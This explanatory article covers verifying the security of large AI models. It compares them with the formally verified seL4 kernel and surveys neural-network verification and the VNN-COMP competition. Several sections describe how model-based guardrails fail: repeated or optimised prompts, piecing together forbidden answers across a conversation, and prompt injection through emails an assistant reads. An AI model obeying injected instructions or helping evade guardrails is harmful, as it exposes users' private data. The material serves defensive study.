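# Verifying the security and privacy of large AI models

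## What a security guarantee is and why small systems are easier to verify

Verifying the security or privacy of an AI model means producing evidence, which people other than its developer can check, that the model or the system around it has a stated property. A hospital may want to know that a model trained on its files will not repeat a patient's record to a stranger. A customer who pays for an expensive model may want to know that the answers do not come from a cheaper one. The models discussed here are large neural networks, whose behaviour depends on up to about a trillion numbers that were learned rather than written by a programmer.

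People try to verify the security and privacy of large AI models with mathematical proof, statistics, simulated attacks, cryptography, special hardware and ordinary audits. These methods provide very different guarantees, and it is easy to mistake a weak guarantee for a strong one. Computer security researchers developed a vocabulary for such guarantees decades before these models existed, mostly by working on systems small enough for people to check completely.

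### What a guarantee contains

A security guarantee consists of a property, a threat model and a list of what is trusted. The property is a statement that is either true or false of the system, such as "no user reads a file without permission". The threat model sets out what the attacker can see, change and compute. The list names everything that has to work for the claim to hold. For example, a guarantee might state that someone who can send the server any message, but cannot touch the machine, cannot read another user's files, provided the processor and the operating system work correctly. This is specific enough for a critic to know what to challenge, unlike "our service is secure", which includes none of the three parts.

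Verifying a property requires an exact written statement of it, called a specification. Writing one is often harder than it sounds. For example, "without permission" has no exact meaning until a rule states what each user may do with each file.

Guarantees also differ in strength. For example, a function that returns the absolute value of a 32-bit integer should never return a negative number. On ordinary hardware, this property fails for exactly one of about 4.3 billion possible inputs. The lowest number, −2,147,483,648, has no positive counterpart in 32 bits, so the function typically returns it unchanged.

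Someone who tries a million random inputs will almost certainly miss the one number that breaks the property (the chance of hitting it is about 1 in 4,300). The trials themselves show only that the property holds for the inputs tried. Statistics can extend this to a claim that the property holds with a stated probability over a stated distribution. For example, after 3,000 independent draws without a failure, the tester can say with 95% confidence that fewer than one in a thousand inputs drawn in the same way will fail. That claim is correct here, because the actual failure rate is far lower. The strongest claim, that the property holds for every input, is false, and any attempt to prove it would fail at the number that breaks the property.

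The difference matters because an attacker does not draw inputs at random, but can deliberately choose one that causes a failure, such as −2,147,483,648. A small failure rate over typical inputs is therefore a good measure of the risk of accidents but a poor measure of the risk of attack. A probabilistic guarantee can still hold for any input the attacker picks if the randomness comes from a source he can't control, such as random numbers that the protective mechanism draws itself.

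A verifier is a program that takes a system and a specification and tries to determine whether the system satisfies the specification. It is sound if it never declares a false property true. It is complete if, given enough time, it always decides whether the property holds. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that answers "unknown" to every question is sound. For the absolute-value function on a 32-bit input, a verifier that runs all 4.3 billion inputs is both sound and complete, and it finishes quickly. For a function with two 32-bit inputs, the same method would take nearly 600 years at a billion runs a second. For all but very small systems, verifying a claim about every input therefore requires an argument that covers many inputs at once. A certificate is a result the verifier produces that others can check, together with its assumptions and any probability of error.

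### The reference monitor and the trusted computing base

Around 1970 the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and it commissioned a panel of experts to work out how. The panel's report, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), gave a fairly precise early statement of the idea that a security mechanism should be small enough to check completely. The threat it considered was a malicious user with a legitimate account who could write and run any kind of program to try to take over the machine.

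The panel proposed a reference monitor, a component that checks every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program against a list of what the user may do. One can picture the list as a table with users and programs down the side, files and devices across the top, and the permitted operations in the cells. The monitor has to meet these requirements:

- Nobody can tamper with it.
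- Every access goes through it. If some programs may skip the check, those programs become part of the security mechanism and must meet the same requirements.
- It is small enough that people can analyse and test it completely. Otherwise no one can know that it works in all cases, and there is no basis for certifying the system.

Anderson checked GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the day, against this list. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but it suspended that check whenever the operating system's supervisor was working for the user. If the supervisor is counted as the monitor, then the monitor has 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, which is far too many to analyze completely, and attackers had already got through it in several exercises.

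The panel was also sceptical of "tiger teams", groups that test a system by trying to break into it. Every known team had succeeded so far, but Anderson argued that if one failed, the only honest conclusion would be that nobody knows whether the system is secure. A failed attack provides a guarantee only about the inputs tried, and he gave that guarantee roughly no weight as a basis for certification.

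The panel assumed that the system identifies its users correctly, that guards and locks protect the machine, that communications are safe and that the hardware works. The concept does not cover failures in these areas, so even a perfect monitor would not stop an intruder who logs in with a stolen password.

Three years later, Saltzer and Schroeder generalised the point about size in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. They used "certify" to mean checking that a protection mechanism is accurate, correct and complete. The first of their eight design principles, economy of mechanism, is to keep the design small and simple. The retrospective *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* explains that a simpler design is easier to test and validate.

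The usual goal is to keep the trusted computing base (TCB) small. The TCB is every part of a system whose failure could break the security property. The word "trusted" can be misleading, because it means that the property depends on the part, whether or not anyone has a good reason to rely on it. An operating system is in the TCB of nearly everything that runs on it, even if it is full of undiscovered bugs.

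A single flaw anywhere in the TCB can be enough to break the security guarantee, so whoever inspects the code line by line, or proves theorems about it, has to cover all of it. This is easier when the TCB is small. The Linux kernel is too large for anyone to check in full. According to the *seL4 whitepaper*, an introduction to a very small operating-system kernel, Linux's kernel has about 20 million lines of source code and is estimated to contain tens of thousands of bugs.

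### seL4, a system that people did verify

A kernel is the part of an operating system that runs with full control of the hardware. A microkernel is a kernel that keeps only a few functions and leaves the rest, such as device drivers, to run as ordinary programs. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) described a microkernel of 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. They also presented what they believed to be the first formal proof that a complete general-purpose kernel meets its specification.

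The proof connects three descriptions of the kernel. The abstract specification gives the effect of each operation that a program can request. The executable specification adds how the kernel produces that effect, down to its data structures. The third description is the C code, which the compiler turns into the running kernel. The team proved that the C code refines the executable specification, and that the executable specification refines the abstract one. To prove refinement, one picks a relation R between the states of a lower description and those of an upper one. Then one shows that, whenever the lower description can move from state s to state s′ and R links s to an upper state σ, the upper description can move from σ to some σ′ that R links to s′. If this holds for every possible step, the C code never does anything that the specification rules out.

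People devised the proof, and a program called Isabelle/HOL checked every step. The proof allows programs outside the kernel to do anything with the memory and registers they can access, so it covers friendly, buggy and hostile programs alike. As long as the proof's assumptions hold, the kernel cannot crash, enter an endless loop, or be subverted by malformed requests.

A specification permits any behaviour it does not exclude. For example, seL4's abstract specification lets the scheduler choose any program that is ready to run, or choose to idle, so a kernel that idled forever would satisfy it. The executable specification rules this out by fixing an order of priority. The seL4 team acknowledged that a proof of this kind carries over any mistakes in the specification, but argued that the abstract specification is about a third of the size of the C code and easier to reason about.

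All this took about 200,000 lines of proof, or roughly 23 for each line of C. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the kernel, puts that at 3,500 printed pages. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) later broke down the labour, including the work on further proofs added by then.

| Work | What it established | Person-years |
|---|---|---|
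| Designing and writing the kernel | – | 2.2 |
| Functional correctness | The C code follows the specification | 20.5, of which 9 went into reusable tools |
| Integrity | Programs cannot change data without authority | 0.6 |
| Confidentiality | Programs cannot learn data without authority | 3.4 |
| Binary verification | The compiled machine code follows the C code | 2 |

The correctness proof took about nine times as much labour as the kernel. The integrity proof took little labour because the team could prove integrity on the short abstract specification, and refinement extended the result to the code. The team estimated the combined cost of the kernel and correctness proof at $362 per line, against an industry rule of thumb of $1,000 per line for a high grade of conventional certification that gives less assurance. (The 2009 paper gives the latter figure as $10,000, which the team later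 acknowledged was a typo.) People wrote these proofs by hand, and machine-written proofs may change the cost.

Even this proof relies on parts that must be trusted. In 2009 these were the C compiler, the assembly code, the management of the processor's caches, the hardware and about 1,200 lines of code that start the kernel. The binary verification removed the need to trust the compiler. The seL4 Foundation, which now looks after the project, still lists assembly code, start-up code, the interface to the machine, the hardware, and direct memory access, which lets devices write to memory without going through the processor. Its page *What the Proofs Assume* specifies that "hardware works" includes nobody having tampered with it.

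Before the proof of the seL4 kernel's C code began in earnest, student projects and an adaptation to another processor had exposed 16 defects in the code. The proof exposed another 144. Many were simple mistakes, such as typos, misread specifications and a comparison of a "no interrupt" signal with the wrong value, but quite a few of these could still crash the kernel or open a security hole. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs*, nobody has found a functional-correctness defect in the verified code since 2009, while small defects have appeared in every class of unverified code, including start-up code and hardware assumptions. The Foundation has an obvious interest in reporting no defects in the verified code, but much less in reporting defects elsewhere, and the contrast is what one would expect if the proof was effective.

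Line count is only a rough guide to difficulty, though, because a small system with heavily interdependent parts can be harder to verify than a larger one with more separate parts. Much of the labour went into more than 150 invariants, which are facts about the kernel's data that every operation has to preserve, such as "every reference points to an object of the expected type". A new feature can bring new invariants, which the team then has to check against the whole kernel. When Klein and colleagues added interrupts and memory management, the design grew by 37% and re-verification took about 32% of the time already spent, which is close to proportional. A later change touched less than 5% of the code but took about a person-year, 17% of the original proof effort, because it broke invariants that the rest of the kernel relied on.

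### Neural networks and language models

A neural network is a function that does arithmetic on lists of numbers, one layer at a time. Each unit in a layer multiplies its inputs by its own weights, adds up the results and adds a constant, which also counts as a weight. In the simplest common design, it then applies the ReLU function, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. For example, if a unit has weights 2 and −1 and constant 0.5, then for the inputs 3 and 1 it computes 6 − 1 + 0.5 = 5.5 and passes on 5.5. For the inputs 1 and 3, it computes 2 − 3 + 0.5 = −0.5 and passes on 0.

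A whole layer computes ReLU(Wx + b), where x is the list of inputs, W the table of weights and b the list of constants. The output of one layer is the input of the next. Without the ReLU or some other nonlinear function, any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single layer, because successive rounds of multiplying by weights and adding constants can be combined into one.

Training sets the weights, which start as random numbers. A program feeds the network an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, works out which direction of change in each weight would shrink the error, and adjusts each weight slightly in that direction. It repeats this an enormous number of times. Nobody chooses the value of a particular weight, and no document records what that weight is for. Inference is running the finished network on an input with the weights held fixed.

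A language model is a neural network that predicts text. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of perhaps 100,000, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The network's layers are more elaborate than the ones above, but they still do arithmetic with learned weights. They produce a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. After "she poured the", for example, "tea" might get 0.3 and "wine" 0.2. To generate text, such as a chatbot's answer, the software draws a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. It repeats this until it draws a token that marks the end.

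Because the model draws its tokens at random, the same prompt can lead to different answers, so a claim about what a model writes in reply to even one prompt is usually a claim about probabilities. There are also too many possible prompts to check one by one. With 100,000 tokens to choose from, there are 10^50 possible prompts of ten tokens.

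## Why a large neural network makes the trusted part of a system large

A bank might run a chat assistant on a language model and put customer records into the model's prompt, along with an instruction to discuss an account only with its owner. If no other component checks the answers, the model acts as a reference monitor and is part of the trusted computing base (TCB), because one wrong answer can leak a customer's data. Anderson's panel required a reference monitor that nobody can tamper with and that people can analyse completely. The model meets neither requirement, since anyone who types a message influences how it works, and nobody knows how to analyse its weights completely.

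### A monitor that works 99% of the time

Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, argue that relying on a model in this way makes the TCB probabilistic and opaque. They contrast the model with the no-execute bit, which marks a region of memory in hardware so that the processor won't run its contents as instructions. Other protections can build on that bit because it works every time. When a developer trains a model never to do something, the rule holds only with some probability, which depends on the prompt and the rest of the model's input.

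Their example is a monitor that correctly denies unauthorised access 99% of the time. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of getting through, the probability that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. After 459 attempts, it passes 99%. If the monitor's failure rate is cut to 0.01%, the attacker needs 10,000 attempts to reach the same 63%, which a script can easily send.

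Real attempts are rarely independent. If the failures come from the random drawing of tokens, the attacker can repeat one prompt and the calculation is about right. If they come from the wording, the attacker gains nothing by repeating a blocked prompt, but may do much better than 1% on the next attempt by learning from each refusal. The random drawing does not protect the bank either. The attacker can't control it, but the prompt sets the probabilities, so the attacker can search for a prompt that makes the wrong answer likely. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that models compute with continuous quantities, which lets attackers use optimisation methods to find such prompts efficiently.

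A security mechanism can be acceptable even if it works only with some probability. An attacker could guess a random 128-bit key, for example, but anyone can calculate that a given guess has about a 1 in 3.4 × 10^38 chance of being right. No comparable calculation exists for a model's refusals. Always choosing the highest-scoring token would make the model deterministic, so the same prompt would always get the same answer, but nobody would know which prompts still get a wrong one.

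Christodorescu and colleagues suspect that provable defences on top of such a model may be impossible, and they recommend correcting its decisions with deterministic information from outside it. They cite SkillFence, which uses a person's browsing history and installed apps to catch a voice assistant's misunderstandings. Some agent designs remove the model from the trusted computing base (TCB) altogether.

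### What one deployed model depends on

The model's weights are only one of the parts that have to work for the bank's rule to hold. Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, give an idea of the sizes involved, and the largest now have well over a trillion weights. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, describes two such models in *Kimi K3* and *Kimi K2.5* (2026). It released Kimi K3's weights in July 2026, together with three pieces of training infrastructure (Lv, 2026, *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*). *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026) documents a server that ran a smaller model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

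| Part | How a fault could break the bank's rule | Size or make-up in a recent example |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The model gives account details to the wrong person | 2.8 trillion numbers in Kimi K3 |
| Training data | Bad examples produce weights that break the rule | About 15 trillion tokens of text and images in one stage of training for Kimi K2.5 |
| Training code | A bug or a planted change produces different weights | Includes the three infrastructure projects released with Kimi K3 |
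| Inference software | It miscalculates, or mixes up two customers' conversations | Handles 284 billion weights, mostly in 4-bit and 8-bit formats, for DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
| Operating system and drivers | Another program reads the prompts from memory | Tens of millions of lines in the Linux kernel alone |
| Chips | They calculate wrongly or leak data between programs | Two processors and four accelerators, each with two computing dies, in the DeepSeek-V4-Flash server |

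Kimi K3 has more than 300 million weights for each of the 8,700 lines of C in the verified seL4 kernel. The ratio is only a rough guide, because a weight is not a line of code. Still, a person who looked at one weight per second would need about 89,000 years to look at them all. They would also learn little, because a weight of 0.0137 has no stated purpose, whereas a line of code that rejects an invalid request can be compared with the specification.

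*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model with 1.6 trillion weights that uses 49 billion of them for each token, because the network routes each token through 6 of its many "experts", which are blocks of weights. All 1.6 trillion still belong to the trusted computing base (TCB), because the text helps determine which experts run, and an attacker can write part of the text.

Training data and training code are in the trusted computing base (TCB) for much the same reason that the C compiler was in seL4's. A later proof about seL4's machine code removed the compiler from its TCB. Verifying the finished weights directly would likewise remove the training process, but a developer would need a specification to verify them against.

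### Obstacles to checking the weights

Words such as "harmful" have no specification. In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2025) acknowledges that good and bad behaviour have no universal definition, so he works with whatever policy an operator has set. Even that policy may not settle a particular case. His example is the request "Show me how people break encryption systems used by banks", which could come from a historian, a student of cryptography or a thief.

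Privacy is easier to define for a program with a single secret bit. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) counts the bit as confidential if the program publishes exactly the same values whether the bit is 0 or 1. This definition is precise but ignores timing, so a program that answers more slowly when the bit is 1 still passes. It is also the wrong rule for the bank's assistant, whose answers are supposed to depend on account data. The right rule would need to state who may learn what, and cover hints and summaries as well as exact figures. It would also need to cover whole conversations, because an attacker can assemble a forbidden answer from several permitted ones, a technique that *LLM Censorship* (2023) calls Mosaic Prompting.

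Agents make this harder because the right permissions change with the task. An Android developer can fix an app's permissions in advance because the app has a fixed purpose. Christodorescu and colleagues contrast this with an agent asked to comment on one issue on GitLab, a site for software projects. The agent needs only write access to one comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent needs different permissions, and by then its context may already contain text from strangers. Some component has to work out the new policy from the user's plain-language request, and any mistake it makes becomes part of the specification.

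A neural network also lacks modules that people can check one by one. Klein and colleagues could state what each function in the kernel was supposed to do. A network's layers have clear boundaries, but the numbers that pass between them have no documented meaning. Training adjusts all the weights together and doesn't assign a job such as "check who is asking" to a particular group of them. Researchers can sometimes work out afterwards what a group does, but this doesn't show that the other weights play no part in that job.

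Instructions and data also reach the model through the same channel. The bank's rule, the customer's question and an email that the assistant looks up all become one sequence of tokens. The model can then follow an instruction in the email as if the bank had written it, which is called prompt injection. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre distinguishes this problem from older injection attacks, where the software that executes the instructions can enforce a boundary between them and the data (cited in Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026, *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*).

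An agent cannot ignore every instruction from outside, because it has to follow a tool's documentation to use the tool. Christodorescu and colleagues compare agents with web browsers, which load scripts from many sites. A browser usually has a record of the address a script came from and can confine the script accordingly. Current agents have no equally reliable record of an instruction's source and no equally firm way to confine its effects.

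Finally, nobody wrote the network's behaviour as code, so developers can't correct it line by line. Each defect that people found in seL4 was in a specific part of the code, but when a model leaks a record, there is usually no single faulty weight to change. Developers instead train the model further on examples of the right behaviour, which changes many weights and can alter unrelated answers. A check of the old network is therefore only weak evidence about the new one.

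### The case for calling a network simple

In one respect, a neural network is among the simpler things that computers run. The core of an inference program repeats a handful of operations, and a basic version takes perhaps a thousand lines of code. A network built from additions, multiplications and simple nonlinear functions also always finishes after a fixed amount of computation, as Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) note in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, whereas many ordinary programs have no such guarantee.

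This lets people check some useful properties. They could prove that a small inference program multiplies the right numbers, stays within its own memory and stops, much as they did for the seL4 kernel. Production software is larger because it must spread the work over many chips and handle compressed weights, but its specification is still ordinary mathematics. The weights also stay fixed during inference, so two people can confirm they have the same model by comparing short cryptographic fingerprints of their files.

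But none of this establishes what the model will write. The inference program is like an interpreter, a program that runs other programs, and the weights are like the program being run. A fully verified interpreter will still run malware correctly. Similarly, if the weights make the bank's assistant reveal a balance to a stranger, a verified inference program will still produce that answer.

A compact network can also behave in very complicated ways. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) compares transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, with finite automata, which read a text symbol by symbol and can be in only a limited number of states. In this comparison, both accept or reject texts. For some sets of texts, the smallest automaton that accepts the same texts as a transformer is doubly exponentially larger. With a size parameter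 of 10, doubly exponential growth means something like 2^(2^10), a number with 309 digits.

Some basic questions about transformers are extremely hard to answer, such as whether a transformer accepts any text at all or whether two transformers accept the same texts. Bergsträßer and colleagues proved that these problems are EXPSPACE-complete, which means that the memory needed to solve them grows exponentially with the size of the network in the worst case. A particular trained network may be much easier to analyse, but a short description doesn't guarantee simple behaviour. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) found only a few works that address the verification of transformers.

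### Proofs that no general method exists

In June 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a proof by its senior scientist Apostol Vassilev that no finite set of guardrails is robust against all adversarial prompts. Guardrails are the rules, filters and classifiers meant to stop a model from giving forbidden answers. *IEEE Security & Privacy* had published the paper, *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, in May. The proof adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which implies that any fixed set of mathematical rules leaves some truths unproven.

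In his preprint, Vassilev first assumes that prompts can be of any length and that computing power is unlimited. The set Γ of prompts that a policy blocks is then infinite, because anyone can lengthen a blocked prompt with harmless text. For any fixed number n, the statement "every program that outputs x is longer than n bits" is true for infinitely many prompts x in Γ, because only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer.

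A program can search through all prompts in Γ and all possible proofs, and print the first x for which a checker accepts a proof of the statement. The program contains the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits, and a fixed amount of other code, so for large n it is shorter than n bits. If it printed an x, that x would have a program shorter than n bits, and the statement would be false for that x. So a checker that accepts only valid proofs can never accept a proof of the statement for any prompt, even though the statement is true for infinitely many of them.

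Vassilev's proof does not support the conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy. The unprovable statement is about the length of programs that print a prompt, which has nothing to do with whether a guardrail stops that prompt. The prompts in the proof even come from the set that the policy blocks. The proof also applies to a guardrail that rejects every prompt, even though no prompt can get past it. A theorem about guardrails therefore has to include some requirement that they let acceptable requests through.

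Vassilev's version for real models, which accept prompts only up to a maximum length, has a further problem. A program can contain the prompt that it prints, so once n is somewhat larger than the longest prompt, the statement is false for every x. Vassilev counts this case as satisfying the theorem because the checker accepts no proof, but the theorem requires a true statement that the checker cannot establish.

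NIST concludes from the proof that operators should constantly search for new attacks, update their guardrails and prepare to limit the damage, until an attack takes more resources than attackers have. This advice is sensible, but mainly because attackers keep getting through, and the proof adds little support for it.

Arguments from undecidability are better supported. A question is undecidable if no program can answer it correctly in every case. Turing proved that whether a given program eventually stops is undecidable. Rice's theorem extends this result to any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack. Melo and colleagues apply the theorem to AI. Given any program, one can build a second program that runs the first and then does something harmful. The second program does harm if and only if the first stops, so a perfect test for harm would also determine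 whether any given program stops.

Pérez-Acle gives the example of a program that searches for an exception to Goldbach's conjecture and performs a forbidden action if it finds one. The conjecture, which nobody has proved or refuted, states that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The program looked safe in his tests of up to a million steps, but certifying it as safe would mean proving the conjecture. When a rule forbids a particular action, watching a program for long enough will at least reveal any violation. But under his definition of confidentiality, Pérez-Acle proves that no method can confirm every leak or every absence of one. Part of the reason is that an observer can't tell a program that has stopped publishing from one that is slow.

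Amer and colleagues prove a theorem that accounts for the usefulness of guards, which are programs that inspect a model's outputs. They assume that the model can output any finite string. Under this assumption, a guard can avoid both missed violations and false alarms only when some algorithm can decide which outputs are forbidden, and whenever there is such an algorithm, a perfect guard is possible. If no such algorithm exists, any guard that blocks every forbidden output also blocks infinitely many permitted ones.

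Those mistakes could still be very rare. For any probability distribution over outputs and any small number δ, Amer and colleagues describe a guard that blocks everything forbidden and wrongly blocks a permitted output with probability below δ. The guard passes the permitted members of a finite list that covers more than 1 − δ of the probability, and blocks everything else. No general algorithm can build such guards, but because they exist, the theorem does not imply a minimum average error. A program can enforce some policies perfectly, such as a ban on specific phrases, or on specific actions if it sees every action and can stop it.

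All these undecidability results assume that the text length, memory or running time is unlimited. A deployed network has fixed weights and a maximum input length. Melo and colleagues observe that if the input has L bits, one could run the network on all 2^L inputs and check every output, so the question is decidable. But Kimi K3 accepts up to a million tokens, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would give about 10^5,000,000 prompts of full length, which is too many to check. Melo and colleagues therefore suggest checking each output as it appears and replacing a bad one with a harmless default. This is feasible, but it requires an exact rule for what counts as bad, so the specification problem remains.

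*Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) studies the problem of deciding whether any text makes a transformer produce a given output. For idealised transformers that read texts of any length, the problem is undecidable. It becomes decidable if one limits the length of the text or stores every number in a fixed number of bits, as real computers do. For a general class of these fixed-precision transformers, however, no method can be fast in every case. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) notes that researchers widely regard unlimited precision as unrealistic, so the undecidability results for idealised transformers don't carry over directly to the networks that companies deploy. Verifying a deployed network could still take too long to be practical.

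Running time can again be unlimited when the model is part of an agent. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), an earlier version of their paper, Melo and colleagues explain that a loop around a model may not be guaranteed to end, even though each run of the model is. Capping the number of steps makes the question decidable again. But Pérez-Acle proves that any checker that is always correct about what programs do within a time limit must run for nearly the whole limit on some of them.

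Updates raise a separate problem. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) accepts that verifying a fixed, finite system is possible in principle, but argues that no algorithm can determine in general whether a safety property will survive when a system modifies itself. A developer who controls the updates can avoid this problem by verifying each new version from scratch, but this means repeating all the work with every update.

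Rice's theorem also applies to operating-system kernels, yet people have verified one, seL4. Amer and colleagues point out that a proof about one kernel is not a procedure for judging every program. The seL4 team had to verify only one program, which they had designed with the proof in mind and whose correct behaviour they could specify. Melo and colleagues want AI developers to work similarly, by assembling systems from operations with proven properties. Nobody has yet built a general-purpose language model this way.

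## Proving limits on a network's outputs

Some verifiers take a trained neural network's weights and try to prove that its outputs stay within stated limits for every input in a stated region, even if the region contains infinitely many inputs. This requires an exact specification of the region and the limits, so researchers have mostly verified networks that classify images or control machines, and rarely ones that write text.

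### What a verifier takes in and returns

A verification query consists of a network, an input region and an output condition. ACAS Xu, a standard example, is a set of 45 networks that advise an aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network takes five numbers describing the situation and scores five possible instructions, and the system chooses the instruction with the lowest score. A query might set the region to "another aircraft is close and straight ahead" and the condition to "the instruction to carry on does not get the lowest score".

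For image classifiers, the usual property is robustness, which means that small changes to an image don't change its label. For an image x* that the network labels c, the region contains every image x in which no pixel value differs from that of x* by more than a small number ε. The condition is that f_c(x) − f_i(x) ≥ 0 for every other label i, where f_i(x) is the network's score for label i. With ε = 1/255, each pixel value can move one step up or down on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Such a proof covers only the region around one image, so each image requires a separate proof.

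The verifier returns "proved", a counterexample or "unknown". Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. Checking a claim that no counterexample exists is much harder. Users therefore have to include the verifier in the trusted computing base (TCB), unless it writes out a proof that a small separate program can check.

### Interval bounds and case splits

A small example network has two inputs, x1 and x2, each between 0 and 1, and two hidden units, h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2) and h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1). Its output, y = h1 + h2, is the distance between x1 and x2, so it never exceeds 1. A verifier has to prove this from the weights.

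Interval bound propagation, the method that takes the least computation, replaces every number in the network with a range. The difference x1 − x2 lies between −1 and 1, so h1 lies between 0 and 1. The same is true of h2, so y lies between 0 and 2. The bound y ≤ 2 is correct but loose, because the method treats the ranges of h1 and h2 as independent. In fact, h1 reaches 1 only if x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, while h2 reaches 1 only if x1 = 0 and x2 = 1. In a deep network, the looseness from each layer carries over to the next, and the final range can become too wide to be useful.

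Splitting the problem into cases gives the exact answer. If x1 ≥ x2, then h2 = 0 and y = x1 − x2, which is at most 1. If x1 < x2, then h1 = 0 and y = x2 − x1, which is also at most 1. These cases cover every input, so y ≤ 1. Each case is easy because the network is a linear function once it is fixed which units are on.

Proving limits on a network's outputs is hard because there can be too many cases to check. A unit is undecided if its input is positive at some points in the region and negative at others. With n undecided units, there can be 2^n combinations of on and off. Each ACAS Xu network has only 300 units, but if all of them were undecided, there could be 2^300 combinations, or about 2 × 10^90.

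### Why exact verification is NP-complete

Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that exact verification of ReLU networks, which means deciding whether a counterexample exists, is NP-complete. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and the NP-complete problems are the hardest in it. The counterexample problem belongs to NP because, given the right combination of on and off units, only a set of linear inequalities remains, and computers can solve those quickly. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) lists NP-completeness among the main drawbacks of methods that are both sound and complete.

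Turning 3-SAT, a famous hard puzzle, into a network shows why the question is among the hardest in NP. In 3-SAT, the task is to make each variable true or false so that every clause in a list holds. A clause has a form like "a or b or not c". If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the unit ReLU(c − a − b) equals 1 when this clause fails and 0 when it holds. The network has one such unit per clause, and its first output is 1 minus their sum. When every input is 0 or 1, this output reaches 1 only if every clause holds.

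Inputs such as 0.5 could make the first output reach 1 even when the puzzle has no solution, so a second output has to exclude them. It is the sum of ReLU(a) − ReLU(2a − 1) over all variables a, and each term is zero if a is 0 or 1 and positive anywhere in between. The puzzle therefore has a solution exactly when some input makes the first output at least 1 and the second at most 0. A verifier that was fast on every network would also solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly, which no known algorithm does.

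This result concerns the worst case. Trained networks are not built to encode logic puzzles, and a verifier can often settle a query after checking a tiny fraction of the possibilities.

### Linear relaxation and branch and bound

Better bounds reduce the need for case splits. Linear relaxation, the method behind the verifier CROWN, keeps track of how each unit depends on the inputs. Suppose a unit's input z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive. The graph of ReLU(z) has a bend at zero, and the verifier encloses it between two straight lines:

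αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

The slope α can be any number from 0 to 1. In the tiny network, let z = x1 − x2, which lies between −1 and 1. The upper lines are h1 ≤ (z + 1)/2 and h2 ≤ (1 − z)/2. When the verifier adds them, z cancels, which gives the exact answer, y ≤ 1, without splitting.

Linear relaxation doesn't always do this well. If the output is instead h1 − 2·ReLU(x1 − x2 − 0.5), it rises to 0.5 at z = 0.5 and falls back to 0 at z = 1, so its true maximum is 0.5. The upper line for h1 and the lower line for the new unit give an upper bound of (z + 1)/2 − 2α(z − 0.5). The largest value of this bound is 1 when α = 0 and 0.75 when α = 1/4. No other slope α gives a smaller maximum than 0.75, so these lines alone cannot prove that the output stays below 0.6, although it does.

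Branch and bound combines the two ideas. The verifier computes bounds, and if they are too loose, it splits the problem on one undecided unit and bounds each half separately. Here it would split on the sign of z. If z is negative or zero, both units are off and the output is 0. If z is positive, then h1 = z and the input to the other unit lies between −0.5 and 0.5. Choosing α = 1/2 gives an upper bound of z − (z − 0.5) = 0.5, which is exact, so one split is enough to settle the query.

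On a larger network, the verifier keeps splitting the parts it cannot settle and drops each part once the bounds prove the property there. In exact arithmetic this process must eventually finish, because a network with no undecided units is linear, but it may take too long to be practical. If the network has few inputs, the verifier can split the input ranges instead.

### What the annual competition measures

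Researchers have compared their verifiers in a yearly competition, VNN-COMP, since 2020. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2025 edition. Seven tools competed on 16 benchmarks in the regular track, and an extended track had nine more benchmarks. Each task consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and the limits within a benchmark normally add up to at most six hours. The organisers run all the tools themselves on rented machines of equal cost.

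A tool gets 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, nothing for "unknown" or a timeout, and −150 points for a wrong answer. The organisers then scale the points on each benchmark so that the best tool gets 100. One wrong answer cancels 15 right ones, so guessing raises a tool's expected score only if it is right more than 93.75% of the time. The penalty discourages unsound answers but doesn't prevent them.

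The organisers usually don't know the right answers in advance. If two tools disagree, the one that claims a violation has to supply a counterexample that works. A false proof can therefore go unnoticed if no tool finds a counterexample. Two of the benchmarks address this. SAT ReLU consists of logic puzzles with known answers, turned into networks much like the one above. SoundnessBench contains counterexamples that its designers made hard to find, so in the 2025 edition any "proof" on it probably indicated a bug in the verifier.

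The 2026 edition was larger, with 13 tools and 3,373 tasks in the regular track, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026). The table shows the seven tools from 2025 and the newcomer that took second place in 2026. The scores are for the regular track, with a maximum of 1,600 in 2025 and 2,400 in 2026.

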